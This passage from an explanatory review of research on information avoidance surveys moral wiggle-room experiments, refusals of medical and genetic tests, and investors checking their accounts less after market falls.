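The interviews give better evidence that people have several motives. Germans who did not want to know one fact about their own or their partner's death usually did not want to know the others, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.83. But the average correlation between answers to the grim questions and answers to the pleasant ones was only 0.16. People who don't want to know when they will die are barely more likely than others to want their Christmas presents to be a surprise, so a general dislike of knowing can't explain much of either choice.

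### Knowledge creates duties

A person who knows that their choice will hurt someone may feel obliged to choose differently. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people stay ignorant to escape such obligations. They paired each decision-maker with an anonymous stranger and offered a choice between option A and option B. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, sets out the payoffs, with the decision-maker's first:

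| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 and $1 | $6 and $5 |
| Option B | $5 and $5 | $5 and $1 |

Some decision-makers knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's. Of these, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four dollars more. Others knew only that the two situations were equally likely, but could click a button for free to see which one they were in. In this group, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those people took the $6. Among those who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% took the $6.

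Someone who cared only about how the money was shared would have clicked, since clicking was free and let them choose the fair option in either situation. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Staying ignorant let them take the extra dollar without seeing themselves as selfish. Spiekermann gives the everyday example of a frequent flyer who avoids reading about the emissions from air travel but likes hearing that planes are becoming more efficient.

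Spiekermann also gives a more charitable interpretation, which he and Weiss had proposed. Some people may believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know that someone will otherwise lose out. They would then be following an undemanding rule and would not need to deceive themselves.

Either way, the button told people nothing about their own prospects, because A always paid them $6. People who avoided it because knowing would oblige them to be generous should be willing to look once they had chosen, whereas people who wanted to be spared an unpleasant fact should be at least as reluctant afterwards, when it was too late to put things right. *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) explains that avoiding the information lets people go on believing they would have been generous if they had known. An earlier version of the paper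 reports that many people looked after deciding but not before, and that some paid to stay ignorant. We would expect this of people avoiding an obligation, but a wish to avoid painful facts doesn't easily explain it.

The original result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind version. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies that used the same game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people, or 45%, stayed ignorant. The share ranged from 16% to 73% across studies. In a broader analysis, *Ignorance by choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues estimated that 40% of people avoid easily obtained information about their effect on others, and that this ignorance reduces altruistic behavior by 15.6 percentage points.

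Researchers are less sure how much of this ignorance is an excuse. They had usually compared the share of people who stay ignorant with the share who are selfish when they know the facts. In the original experiment, 44% stayed ignorant and 26% were selfish when informed, which leaves 18% who apparently wanted an excuse. But some of those people may not have bothered to click. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, therefore added a version in which the decision-maker divided the money between two strangers. This decision-maker had no selfish choice to excuse and could look at the facts, then do whatever seemed fairest without giving up any money.

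In experiments with 4,626 people, Exley and Kessler found that many stayed ignorant even when their own money wasn't at stake, and that concern about appearing selfish could explain at most 19% to 34% of the ignorance when it was. For example, if 50% of people stay ignorant when their own money is at stake and 38% do when it isn't, that concern could explain at most 12 of the 50 points, or 24%. Exley and Kessler suggest that the rest may come from inattention, laziness, confusion, or a dislike of bad news or of choosing between other people's interests.

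This result is evidence against treating the refusal of free information as proof of a motive. People only had to click a button and read a table, so an economist would call the information free, yet a large share did not look even when they had nothing obvious to gain from ignorance. Grossman found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose explicitly whether to look, and fewer still when they would see the information unless they declined it. That could be because ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who has explicitly chosen it, or because the new screens caught the attention of people who had not been concentrating.

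*Willful ignorance* (Dana and van der Weele, 2026) considers the instrumental value of information. By that measure, a person who would take the $6 whatever it did to the stranger loses nothing by not clicking, so their ignorance needs no special explanation. The puzzling cases are people who would have chosen differently if they had known. The original experiment can't identify them because it compared separate groups and did not observe each person's choice both with and without the information.

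Defenders of the feelings view reply that guilt is a feeling too. *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst (2026)*, a review by Yaniv Shani and Marcel Zeelenberg, argues that people avoid information to regulate their emotions, in private matters as well as moral ones, and that they seek out painful and useless information when not knowing is worse. According to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study*, a summary of the review, shoppers check the price of things they have already bought to find out whether they overpaid. It adds that people who would rather not know how they affect others will look if their ignorance could cause serious harm.

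This makes the theory broad enough to cover responsibility, but also harder to test. If people look away only when the truth would hurt more than uncertainty, either choice fits the theory. To make a prediction, a researcher would have to measure beforehand which one a person finds harder to bear.

### Some information does not deserve trust

Every example so far has assumed that the information is true and relevant. In *Information avoidance: A critical conceptual review* (2024), the information scientists Hicks, McKenzie and colleagues object that most research on avoidance makes the same assumption. They point out that official advice is sometimes out of date, incomplete or contradictory. A patient may have good reason to doubt a diagnosis, and insurers or employers may use health information against the person it describes. Hicks and colleagues argue that researchers who ignore such reasons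 end up blaming people for avoiding information and describing them as anxious, lonely or unable to cope.

Hicks and colleagues compared 36 terms that researchers have used for avoiding information and proposed a broader definition. It includes taking in less information or taking it in more slowly, and excluding information because of how one perceives it, for example as unreliable. By this definition, a person who mutes a source of false rumors is avoiding information. But Golman and colleagues have in mind people who avoid the conclusion they would reach if they looked at the information without bias, which assumes that the information is worth looking at. A survey based on the broader definition would find more avoidance, much of it sensible.

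The criticism is less fair to economists who, like Golman and colleagues, treat the comfort of not knowing as a real benefit. Mistrust alone also explains less than it may seem to. If the person in the illness example thought the test was no better than a coin toss, a positive result would leave their estimated risk at 20%. They would have no reason to want the test, but they could ignore the result, so they would have no reason to fear it either.

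They would need some further reason to refuse a free test, such as a fear of being misled or of what others will do with the result. Suppose a positive result would reach an insurer and leave the person 20 points worse off. With a 20% chance of illness, the average loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, which is more than the 3.2 points they gain from early treatment. They would refuse this test but accept the same one if it were anonymous. Someone protecting their mood would still refuse an anonymous test from a source they trusted, even if treatment were available. Someone who mistrusts a clinic should also doubt its good news, so a person who believes its all-clears but not its bad results probably has another reason for doubting it.

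Golman and colleagues would add that mistrust can itself be a way of avoiding a conclusion. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited people with strong views for or against the death penalty and showed them two studies, one suggesting it deters crime and one suggesting it doesn't. Each group thought the study it disagreed with was less convincing and less well done, and the two groups ended up further apart than before.

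People can reasonably doubt a source that contradicts what they already believe. Suppose two people, neither of whom wishes to protect a belief, think a source is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss. One is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime, the other only 10% sure, and the source says that it doesn't. By the rules of probability, the first person's trust in the source should fall from 50% to about 17%, and the second person's should rise to about 64%. The first person should still become less sure about deterrence, going from 90% to 75%, so doubting the source doesn't justify ignoring it. To show that someone's mistrust comes from how they want things to be, whether the subject is the death penalty or AI, a researcher would first have to account for what that person already believed.

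## Who refuses medical and genetic tests, and why

Medical tests are useful for comparing the two views because they have definite results and researchers can count who refuses them. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova et al., 2025) combined 92 studies with six sets of American survey data, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. It estimated that about 30% of people avoid medical information or are likely to.

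That figure combines actions and intentions. Some of the studies recorded people refusing a test, staying away from doctors or not returning for a result, while others asked people how likely they were to avoid information. Offer and colleagues define avoidance as behavior "designed to prevent or delay" getting information that may be unwelcome, but a missed appointment isn't enough to establish why the patient missed it. People without health insurance avoided information slightly more than people with it, so some of them may have been put off by the cost.

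| Disease | Estimated share who avoid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13% to 36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25% to 39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2% to 81% |

Avoidance seems to be most common for the diseases that doctors can do least about. But the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the true order could be different, and the estimate for Alzheimer's comes from only three studies. Even if the order is right, it doesn't support either view over the other, because people have less reason to take a test when there is no treatment, whether or not they dread the result.

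### Who avoids

Offer and colleagues also looked for traits correlated with avoidance. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one predicts the other perfectly.

| Trait | Correlation with avoidance |
|---|---|
| Expecting stigma from a diagnosis | 0.36 |
| Confidence in managing one's health | −0.28 |
| Feeling overloaded with information | 0.26 |
| Trust in the medical system | −0.25 |
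| Fatalism | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | 0.14 |
| Feeling threatened by the disease | 0.00 |

Anxiety accounts for about 2% of the differences between people in avoidance (0.14 squared), and a sense of threat for none. Both should be near the top of this table if fear were the main reason for avoidance. Overload and mistrust, which are central to the second view, account for more, though neither for more than 7%.

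However, the average correlation of zero for threat may combine two opposite effects. People who think they are in danger have both more to dread and more to gain from a test. In some studies they avoided information more than other people did (correlations up to 0.28), and in others they avoided it less (down to −0.42). Some of the stronger predictors also involve feelings. Stigma can bring shame as well as practical harm, and people who doubt that they could cope with a disease may dread hearing about it.

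The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health*, a press release about the study, calls lack of trust "one of the main reasons driving this behavior". The data don't establish this, because researchers only observed people in 87% of the studies, so mistrust could cause avoidance, result from it or share a cause with it. Offer and colleagues report a much stronger link between trust and avoidance in Africa (−0.73) than in North America (−0.20), but the African figure equals the most extreme result of any single study, so it appears to rest on one study. They had planned to examine whether avoidance harms people's health or happiness, but found too little data.

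### A test that is never wrong

Knowing what each person believed and what their real risk was helps explain why people refuse tests. Oster and colleagues had data on both for people at risk of Huntington's disease, which causes involuntary movements, mental decline and psychiatric problems. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. There is no cure, though a drug can ease the movements.

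The child of a parent with Huntington's has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and everyone who inherits it falls ill if they live long enough. Since 1993, people have been able to find out for certain whether they carry it by taking a blood test. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, but most testing centers require people to see a neurologist and a genetic counselor first, which may double the total cost.

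A person's risk of carrying the gene falls the longer they go without symptoms, and rises if early symptoms appear. Of 100 people who each have a parent with the disease, about 50 carry the gene. If 40 of those carriers have developed symptoms by a certain age, 10 of the 60 people who are still well are carriers, so each of the 60 has a risk of about 17%. According to Oster and colleagues, the real risk for someone without symptoms falls from about 47% at age 25 to 10% at age 55.

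Their data come from a study that began in 1999 and followed 1,001 people at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada for up to ten years. All of them knew they were at risk, and none had taken the test when they joined. About every nine months, they answered questions, including one that asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to carry the gene. An examiner who did not know their genetic status then checked them for signs of the disease, but did not tell them the conclusion.

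Over the ten years, about 7% of the participants who were unsure of their status took the test, and only about 5% took it before showing signs of the disease. People who had already taken the test could not join the study, which might make these figures too low, but Oster and colleagues found similar rates among people at risk in general.

The share of these people who went untested is far higher than the 40% avoidance rate that Offer and colleagues estimate for Huntington's from six other studies. Part of the gap may come from asking people about their intentions, since Oster and colleagues note that people are much keener on genetic tests when the offer is hypothetical.

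An early version of their paper shows how testing varied with risk. The examiners scored each person's movements, with higher scores for clearer signs of the disease:

| Movement score | Estimated risk of carrying the gene | Share who went on to take the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 54% | 0.9% |
| 4 to 6 | 60% | 2.3% |
| 7 to 10 | 75% | 4.0% |
| 11 or more | 98% | 4.6% |

People were more likely to take the test when their risk was high or when new signs had appeared since their last visit. Growing older without symptoms was good news, but it did not make them more likely to take it. This is the reverse of the ostrich effect, in which a hint of bad news makes people look less. It is more surprising because the disease is incurable, so people at high risk could not hope for treatment. They could still use the result to plan their lives, but few people wanted it, even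 in the highest-risk group.

### What untested people believed and did

People with few signs of the disease put their chance of carrying the gene at about 40% on average, which was close to the truth. People with clear signs gave almost the same answer. Among those whose examiner was at least 99% confident that they had the disease, the average answer was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance that they carried the gene. When the real risk was 10 percentage points higher, people's estimates were only about 1 point higher.

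People who underestimated their risk may not have noticed their symptoms, which are easier for a trained examiner to see. Oster and colleagues allowed for this by checking how often people who knew they had the gene noticed symptoms at each stage. For example, if certain signs imply a 90% risk but only half of known carriers with those signs notice them, a fair average estimate for the group would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, because those who noticed nothing would still have reason to say 50%. Even after this adjustment, people's estimates were much too low.

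Many people also say "50%" when they have no idea, but excluding everyone who gave that answer made little difference. The mental decline the disease causes doesn't explain the pattern well either, because people with mild signs showed it too, and confusion should produce answers that are too high as often as too low.

The 11% who saw no chance of carrying the gene are the hardest to explain without wishful thinking. Someone who failed to notice any of their symptoms could reasonably answer 50%, or less if they were older, but not zero. Some may have misunderstood the question, but all had joined a study for people who knew they were at risk.

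Oster and colleagues then compared people who were certain that they carried the gene with people who were certain that they did not, looking at how often each group had made eight kinds of life changes in the past year. The groups differed on five of them. Carriers were more than twice as likely to retire, and more likely to divorce, make a major change in their finances or change their recreation. They were also more likely to have a pregnancy, perhaps because they expected a shorter life and did not want to wait, though that result comes from a small number of people.

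People who were unsure behaved almost exactly like those who knew they were free of the disease. In the early version of the paper, which combined a slightly different set of changes, carriers were 11 percentage points more likely than noncarriers to have made a given change. Among unsure people with the clearest signs of the disease, the difference was about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

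For someone with a 40% risk, living as a healthy person may be sensible, because they have to choose one plan or the other, such as whether to retire early. People with a risk above 90% are more revealing, because they were very probably following the wrong plan. But they didn't believe their risk was that high, and their choices fit what they said they believed. The main question is why their beliefs were so far off.

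### Why Oster and colleagues reject the standard model

Few people take the test, but Oster and colleagues don't think low uptake alone disproves the standard model, in which information matters only for decisions. People also neglect their retirement savings, at a large cost to themselves, without being afraid of them. They might likewise skip the test because it is more trouble than it looks.

Their first objection is that the standard model has no place for beliefs that are consistently too hopeful. It could account for people living as though they were healthy, but only if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Write Φ for the harm of living as a sick person when you are healthy, and Ω for the harm of living as a healthy person when you are sick. At a risk of p, someone should live as a healthy person as long as

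p × Ω < (1 − p) × Φ

At a risk of 90%, this means 0.9 × Ω must be less than 0.1 × Φ, so Φ must be more than nine times as large as Ω. Retiring too early, for example, would have to be more than nine times as bad as retiring too late. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public which they would prefer if they couldn't do something at the ideal age. Half would rather retire too late than too early, and 57% would rather have children too late than too early. These near-even splits don't suggest such a lopsided preference, though the survey did not measure how strongly people felt or include people at risk of Huntington's.

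Their second objection is that people mostly take the test once they know they are ill, although it is most useful before symptoms appear, while they still have decisions to make. About 30% of participants with acknowledged symptoms had taken it, and in a separate study 75% of untested people who had noticed symptoms went on to take it. If people avoided the test because of the price or the effort, they should have avoided it after noticing symptoms too.

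This second objection is weaker than the first. A test result can serve as proof for a disability claim, and someone whose illness is already obvious has little left to hide from an insurer. Late testing could therefore be sensible even for people who were never afraid of the result.

The lack of a cure clearly helps explain why so few people test early. Testing is more common for some more treatable diseases. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which about 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer took a genetic test, as did about 40% of those with a family history of colon cancer. But while the lack of a treatment makes a test less useful, it doesn't cause people to misjudge their own risk.

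People may also refuse the test because they fear losing insurance, and many who take it pay for it themselves to keep the result private. In Canada, where public health care removes much of this worry, about 7% took the test early, compared with 5% in the United States. If health insurance were the main obstacle, the gap should be larger. However, public health care doesn't help with life insurance, so Canadians still have some reason to worry.

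The participants gave other reasons. When they joined the study, they rated how important various reasons had been in their decision not to take the test. Only 20% said cost was important, and only 8% said the process took too long, which suggests that the burden of counseling was not a major cause. But 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. People don't always know their own motives, and "I prefer not to know" partly restates the refusal, but it is still a different answer from "I can't afford it", which was also on the list.

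Oster and colleagues conclude that the evidence best fits a model called optimal expectations, in which untested people keep a comforting belief that the test would take away. The model fits people with clear symptoms quite well. But the fitted model implied that people who live as though they are healthy should put their risk at zero, and most people put it near 40% or 50%. Oster and colleagues suggest that people may treat 50% as a natural answer because it was their risk at birth.

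The model is worse at explaining why people without symptoms refused the test. Their estimates of their own risk were about right, so they had no false belief for the test to destroy. Simple dread explains their refusal better, since they knew the news could well be terrible and did not want to hear it yet.

### Paying not to know

The herpes experiment in the last section removed most of the practical reasons for refusing a test. Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, worked with 194 sexually active people who, according to Claremont Graduate University (2014), were between 18 and 25. The participants read about the two strains of herpes, the first of which usually causes cold sores and the second genital herpes. They then chose between pairs of options such as these:

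- Receive $11 and have your blood tested.
- Receive $1 and have your blood drawn, but not tested.

About one participant in ten would have blood drawn, and one of that person's choices would then be carried out. These participants would have blood drawn whichever option they had chosen, so fear of needles gave them no reason to give up the money. An independent laboratory would send the results confidentially, and the researchers would never see them. Anyone who tested positive could talk to a doctor for free.

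The shares who paid to avoid a test, 5% for the first strain and 16% for the second, come only from the half of the participants who did this part of the study before an unrelated part about lotteries. Among all 194 participants, the figures were 7% and 12%, or 13 and 23 people. By subtraction, 8 of the 98 people who did the lotteries first avoided each test, so in that half the more frightening disease put off no more people than the other. The order of the tasks should not make people less afraid of genital herpes, so the full sample is probably the better guide, and it suggests a smaller effect of dread.

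When the offer was reversed and being tested cost $10, 23% paid for the first test and 25% for the second, more than had paid to avoid knowing.

Ganguly and Tasoff also asked participants whether they would like to know if they had herpes. Of the 25 people who had paid to avoid a test and answered this question, 15 said yes. Those 15 may have misread the choices, changed their minds or wanted to find out some other way. The other 10, about 5% of the participants, said no, and 9 of them gave stress or anxiety as a reason. Five were also worried that other people would find out, and four did not want to feel responsible for infecting anyone.

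*Fantasy and Dread* describes a third experiment, in which 236 people online were asked to imagine being at risk of a fictional, incurable genetic disease. The disease had two forms, one of which they found much more frightening. For each form, 58% said they would take the test right away, while 16% would never take it for the milder form and 15% for the worse one. People's fear of the disease barely predicted how long they would wait to be tested, but those who thought they could put it out of their minds would wait considerably longer. That agrees with Golman and colleagues' theory that people avoid a question when they can otherwise forget it, although imagining a disease is very different from being at risk of one.

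### A small payment in Malawi

Unlike people with Huntington's, people who know they have HIV can get treatment and protect others. Thornton, in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (2008), studied people in rural Malawi who had accepted a free HIV test at home and had to visit a center to get the result. She gave them vouchers worth a random amount between zero and three dollars, which they could cash only if they collected the result. She also placed the centers at random, so some people had to travel farther than others. J-PAL's summary, *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi*, lists 2,812 participants from about 120 villages.

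Without a payment, 34% of people collected their test result. Even the smallest payment doubled that share. Many of the other 66% probably just didn't think the result was worth the trip. If they had all been terrified of what they might learn, such a small payment should not have changed so many minds.

However, the payment measures how far a person's reasons against going outweigh their reasons for going, not how strong their fear is. Suppose learning the result is worth $5 to someone because it would help them plan, the trip costs them 50 cents, and they would pay $4.60 to avoid the distress. Their reasons against going outweigh the benefit by only 10 cents, so a 20-cent voucher would persuade them to go despite their large fear. Some people may be in this position, but it would be an odd coincidence if a third of the participants were.

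The voucher might also have given people an excuse to go. In a village where neighbors can see who visits the center, someone who goes may seem to have reason to worry, and the voucher let them say "I went for the money." In that case the payment would have helped people overcome shame, which Offer and colleagues found to be the strongest predictor of avoidance. J-PAL reports that rapid testing at home did even more than payments to increase the number of people who learned their result. This fits both explanations, because home testing requires no trip and no visible visit.

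Two groups could still have been avoiding the news out of fear. One is the people who refused the original test, whom the voucher experiment did not include. The other is the roughly 30% who did not collect their result even when offered a small payment.

The results were useful to some people who got them. Sexually active people with HIV who had learned their result were three times as likely to buy condoms two months later as those who had not.

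Sometimes people don't need a payment to get tested. In an experiment with university students in Ghana, Adam (*Statistics and Stories*, 2025) found that more students took an HIV test after receiving facts about how common new infections were and where they could get tested nearby. Students who hadn't known about the nearby services had not, strictly speaking, been avoiding a test. If the facts about infections frightened any students away, there were too few of them to cancel out the increase.

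### How often feelings are the reason

In the last section's survey of people at high risk of HIV, about 4% of everyone who took the test said they had stayed away from their result out of fear. In the herpes experiment, 10 people, or about 5%, paid to avoid a result and did not want to know it. Among people at risk of Huntington's, 60% said preferring uncertainty was an important reason for not taking the test.

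These figures measure different things, and people may not admit or realize that they are afraid. But the figures suggest that fear is a minor reason for refusing a test when the disease is treatable or fairly mild, and a common one when it is fatal and incurable. Offer and colleagues' estimate that one in three people avoid medical information is therefore weak evidence of how many do so to protect their feelings.

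Only a few of the refusals in this evidence are hard to explain except as information avoidance. The clearest case is the nine participants who gave up $10 and mentioned stress or anxiety, although some of them also had other worries. Another is the people with obvious signs of Huntington's who saw no chance that they carried the gene. Inconvenience or mistrust of doctors would not lead someone with a sick parent and symptoms of their own to think they were completely safe.

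## When investors stop checking their accounts

Most people decide about a genetic test once, but investors can decide every day whether to look at their accounts. Investment companies record each login, so researchers can compare how often people look after good news and after bad news. An investor who cares how looking will feel has a reason to log in less after the market falls than after it rises by the same amount, while one who looks only to make better decisions has no obvious reason to do so.

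### Fewer logins in falling markets

Karlsson and colleagues used records from Sweden and the United States. Since 2000, Swedes have been able to choose how to invest 2.5% of their pre-tax income as part of the state pension, and 5.3 million people were in the system by 2004. The Swedish data gave total daily logins from January 2002 to October 2004. The American data covered January 2006 to June 2008 and came from Vanguard, an investment company with about 21 million investors.

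Karlsson and colleagues compared the stock market's level each day with its average over the previous four days. They then used regression to estimate how logins changed with the market, holding constant the day of the week, trading, and either a long-term trend or the previous day's logins. In Sweden they could subtract the number of changes people made to their investments, about 1,100 a day, from the 10,900 daily logins. They had no such figures for Vanguard, so they used the volume of trading in the American stock market.

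When the market was 1% higher, 120 to 140 more Swedes looked at their accounts, an increase of just over 1% of the daily average. Vanguard had 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, which Karlsson and colleagues give as 5–6% of the average, although 18,000 is closer to 4%. The Swedish result was less certain, and in one version of the analysis it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

News coverage might explain the pattern if journalists write more about rising markets and so remind people to look at their accounts. Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence that journalists do this, and suggested that any such imbalance might itself exist because audiences prefer good news.

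Another possibility is that people log in because they want to buy shares, and their buying pushes prices up. Karlsson and colleagues reply that prices moved before people logged in. Their main measure included the same day's price, but the Swedish result also held when they used earlier price changes. In the Swedish data, the correlation between look-ups and the market was 0.35 after controlling for the number of trades, while the correlation between trades and the market was only 0.04 after controlling for look-ups. If people had logged in because they wanted to trade, trades should have followed the market more closely than look-ups did.

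These were daily totals, which can't show how any one person behaved. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) followed individual Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008, focusing on 100,000 randomly chosen investors who did not get quarterly statements in the mail. The typical investor logged in on 36 days over the two years and traded on one day, and the researchers compare much of this checking to "shaking the piggy bank".

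Logins were 9.5% lower on the day after the Dow Jones index of American shares fell, and they were also lower when the index had fallen over the previous week or month. Each extra front-page story about the stock market in the *New York Times* or *Wall Street Journal* was associated with about 4% more logins. After allowing for these stories, Sicherman and colleagues still found that a fall on the previous day reduced logins by about 8%, so news coverage does not explain the pattern.

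People also logged in less when traders expected large price swings. A 10-point rise in the VIX, an index of expected volatility, was associated with 4% fewer logins. If people were logging in to find chances to trade, they should have logged in more at such times.

The pattern did not hold after the worst falls. After the Dow lost more than about 3% in a day, investors logged in at least as often as after a day with no change. Most of these falls came during the financial crisis of late 2008. Investors may have been considering whether to rearrange their savings, or been unable to think about anything else.

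### When there is nothing new to learn

Stock markets close on weekends, so an investor who looks on Saturday and again on Sunday sees the same prices twice. Sicherman and colleagues counted the people who logged in on both days, and found about 3% more of them for each 1% that the Dow had gained on Friday. The usefulness of information can't easily explain this, because the Sunday login reveals nothing new and the investor can't trade until Monday. Effort doesn't explain it either, since logging in is equally easy after a good or bad Friday.

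But double logins can rise even if nobody becomes more eager to look a second time. If 10% of investors log in on each day of the weekend, and the two days are independent, 1% log in on both. If good news raises the daily figure to 11%, the share who log in on both days rises to 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21%, a 21% increase. A better test would count only people who had already looked on Saturday, as a later study did.

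Sicherman and colleagues also examined 66,468 investors who held no shares at any time in the two years, and whose retirement savings were in investments such as bonds. Among investors whose logins clearly depended on the stock market, the pattern was reversed:

| | Looked less after the market fell | Looked more after the market fell |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample, mostly invested in shares | 79% | 21% |
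| Investors with no shares | 33% | 67% |

Investors with shares checked their accounts more when the market rose, while those without shares checked more when it fell, so rising markets didn't simply make everyone more interested in their savings. A rising market can be unpleasant news for people without shares, because others are getting richer and they are not. They may also regret having sold their shares. A falling market can be good news for them, since the prices of some bonds rise when shares fall, as those of US government bonds did in 2008. So each group looked more when it had reason to expect to feel good. Sicherman and colleagues argue that account information is about equally useful to both groups. If so, its usefulness can't explain their opposite responses.

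One practical explanation for the reversal is that some bondholders may have checked their accounts after a market fall because they were thinking of buying cheap shares. The percentages in the table are also based on few people. Of the roughly 39,000 investors without shares who ever logged in, only 1,707 (about 4%) had a clear pattern, and the statistical test would pick out about 5% by chance alone. The figures for everyone who logged in are more informative. Among investors without shares, 57% checked more after falls, compared with 45% in the main sample. The same investor's ostrich effect also weakened as the proportion of bonds in their account rose, so the difference isn't only that bonds attract a different kind of person.

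In the main sample, about 11% of investors who logged in were clear ostriches and 3% clearly did the opposite. Chance alone would put about 2.5% in each group, so there may be very few people who reliably look more after bad news. Most investors logged in too rarely to show a clear pattern.

Sicherman and colleagues measured each investor's ostrich effect in 2007, a fairly calm year, and in 2008, the year of the crash. The correlation between the two was 0.39, which suggests a lasting habit. But the correlation between investors' rankings by strength of the effect was only 0.17, so people with extreme patterns probably account for much of the agreement. The effect was stronger among men, older people and those with larger accounts. Someone close to retirement with a large balance has more to gain from watching it, but also more to feel bad about.

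### Investors who looked more after losses

Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014), in *The Meerkat Effect*, planned to study whether anxious people are more prone to the ostrich effect. They found instead that their 617 investors, clients of the British bank Barclays between 2004 and 2009, logged in more after both gains and losses. They compared the investors to meerkats, which put their heads up to look around whenever something happens. In their main analysis, logins were about 6% higher than on a flat day for a 1% rise in the British market, and about 2% higher for a 1% fall.

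These investors checked their accounts more after a rise than after an equal fall, as the ostrich effect predicts, though they did not avoid looking after losses. Duane Seppi, a co-author of both ostrich studies, suggested to Gherzi and colleagues that two effects might explain this. Any 1% move might raise logins by 4% because there is more to see, while good news adds another 2% and bad news takes 2% away. That would give 6% after a rise and 2% after a fall. Any two numbers can be split this way, so the fit is not evidence for the explanation.

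The weekend results are harder to reconcile with an ostrich effect. The investors in Gherzi and colleagues' study logged in more on weekends after either a Friday gain or a Friday loss, and the increase was larger after a loss. They were also more likely to log in on both Saturday and Sunday after a loss, while a similar increase after a gain could have been due to chance. After a loss, they were returning to bad news they had already seen. Some may have been planning what to do on Monday, and others may have been too worried to stop checking.

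Gherzi and colleagues did find one mild ostrich effect. After excluding logins that led to a trade and measuring the market over five days, they found that investors checked their accounts less after losses.

Their clients had also answered four questions about how easily they became stressed or worried. After losses, the more anxious investors increased their logins more steeply than the others. This suggests that feelings influence how people check their accounts, but not that anxiety makes them check less. Golman and colleagues' theory of attention is consistent with this, since anxious investors may already be preoccupied with the loss.

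The samples were very different, which may explain much of the disagreement:

| Source of the records | Investors | Logging in on an average day | Logins after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsson and colleagues, Sweden | 5.3 million pension savers | 0.2% | Lower |
| Karlsson and colleagues, Vanguard | About 21 million investors | 2% | Lower |
| Sicherman and colleagues | 100,000 retirement savers | 12% | Lower, except after extreme falls |
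| Gherzi and colleagues | 617 active investors | 37% | Higher than on flat days, but lower than after equal rises |

Someone saving for a distant retirement can ignore a bad month without much consequence. People who trade often will have to look soon anyway, and Gherzi and colleagues suggest that they may prefer to get bad news over with. The 617 investors in their study were also unusual in other ways. They were the ones who completed a survey that Barclays had invited 19,251 active clients to take, and 93% of them were men.

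Gherzi and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Brown and Kagel that seems to contradict the ostrich effect. Most people holding a falling share chose to see how other shares had done, while only a minority of those holding a rising share did. But people with a falling share had a practical reason to look for a better one, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their feelings from the usefulness of the information.

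### Looking at an overdraft

Bank balances affect daily life more directly than retirement savings do. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2017) studied daily logins, spending and balances using data from a personal finance software company. The published version (2025) compares people with their own past behavior. People checked their accounts more when they had more cash and when their income arrived. They checked less once their balance fell below zero, and less still as the overdraft grew.

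People have practical reasons to log in on payday, such as paying bills or checking that their wages have arrived, so the overdraft result is better evidence that feelings matter. A person going further into debt usually has more reason to watch the account, because another purchase could lead to a fee or a refused payment. The drop in logins at a zero balance is also evidence, because being $10 overdrawn is financially almost the same as having $10 left but looks worse on the screen.

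Still, someone with no money has fewer spending decisions to make and may not need to check their accounts as often. In their 2017 draft, Olafsson and Pagel argued that rational theories of inattention could not explain their findings. They were more cautious in the summary of the published version, where they concluded that ostrich effects are widespread and said they explored several explanations for their findings.

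### Enjoying gains one already knows about

An investor who logs in after a rise may want to find out how much they have made, or may already know and enjoy looking. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, tried to separate these motives. They had records of about 97,400 Barclays brokerage accounts between 2012 and 2016, including which shares each person held, typically only three.

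Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues examined the five trading days after a person bought a share and made no other trades. People were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in if that share had risen the day before than if it had not. After the researchers allowed for changes in the market and in the person's other shares, the difference was 1.5 points, or about 3% of the usual login rate. They reason that people must already have known how the share had performed, because people logging in to find out would have done so equally often whether it had risen or fallen.

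The chance of logging in also jumped where a small loss became a small gain. A share that has risen 0.1% calls for almost the same decisions as one that has fallen 0.1%, so looking should be about equally useful in both cases. The jump might instead reflect how people feel about gains and losses.

These investors also logged in more when the British market as a whole had risen. On average, they logged in on 20% of days. They used Barclays, like the investors Gherzi and colleagues studied, though in later years. So the meerkat pattern doesn't seem to be typical of Barclays investors.

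But as Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues acknowledge, investors may only partly know how their shares have done before they log in. Someone who hears that oil companies had a good day may log in to see how much their own oil shares gained. To get around this, the researchers looked at weekends and public holidays, and counted only people who had already logged in since the market closed. These people were 4.9% more likely to log in again the next day if their recently bought share had risen on the last day of trading. The researchers left out anyone who traded when the market reopened, so people probably weren't logging in to plan Monday's trades. This also avoids the problem with Sicherman and colleagues' count of double logins.

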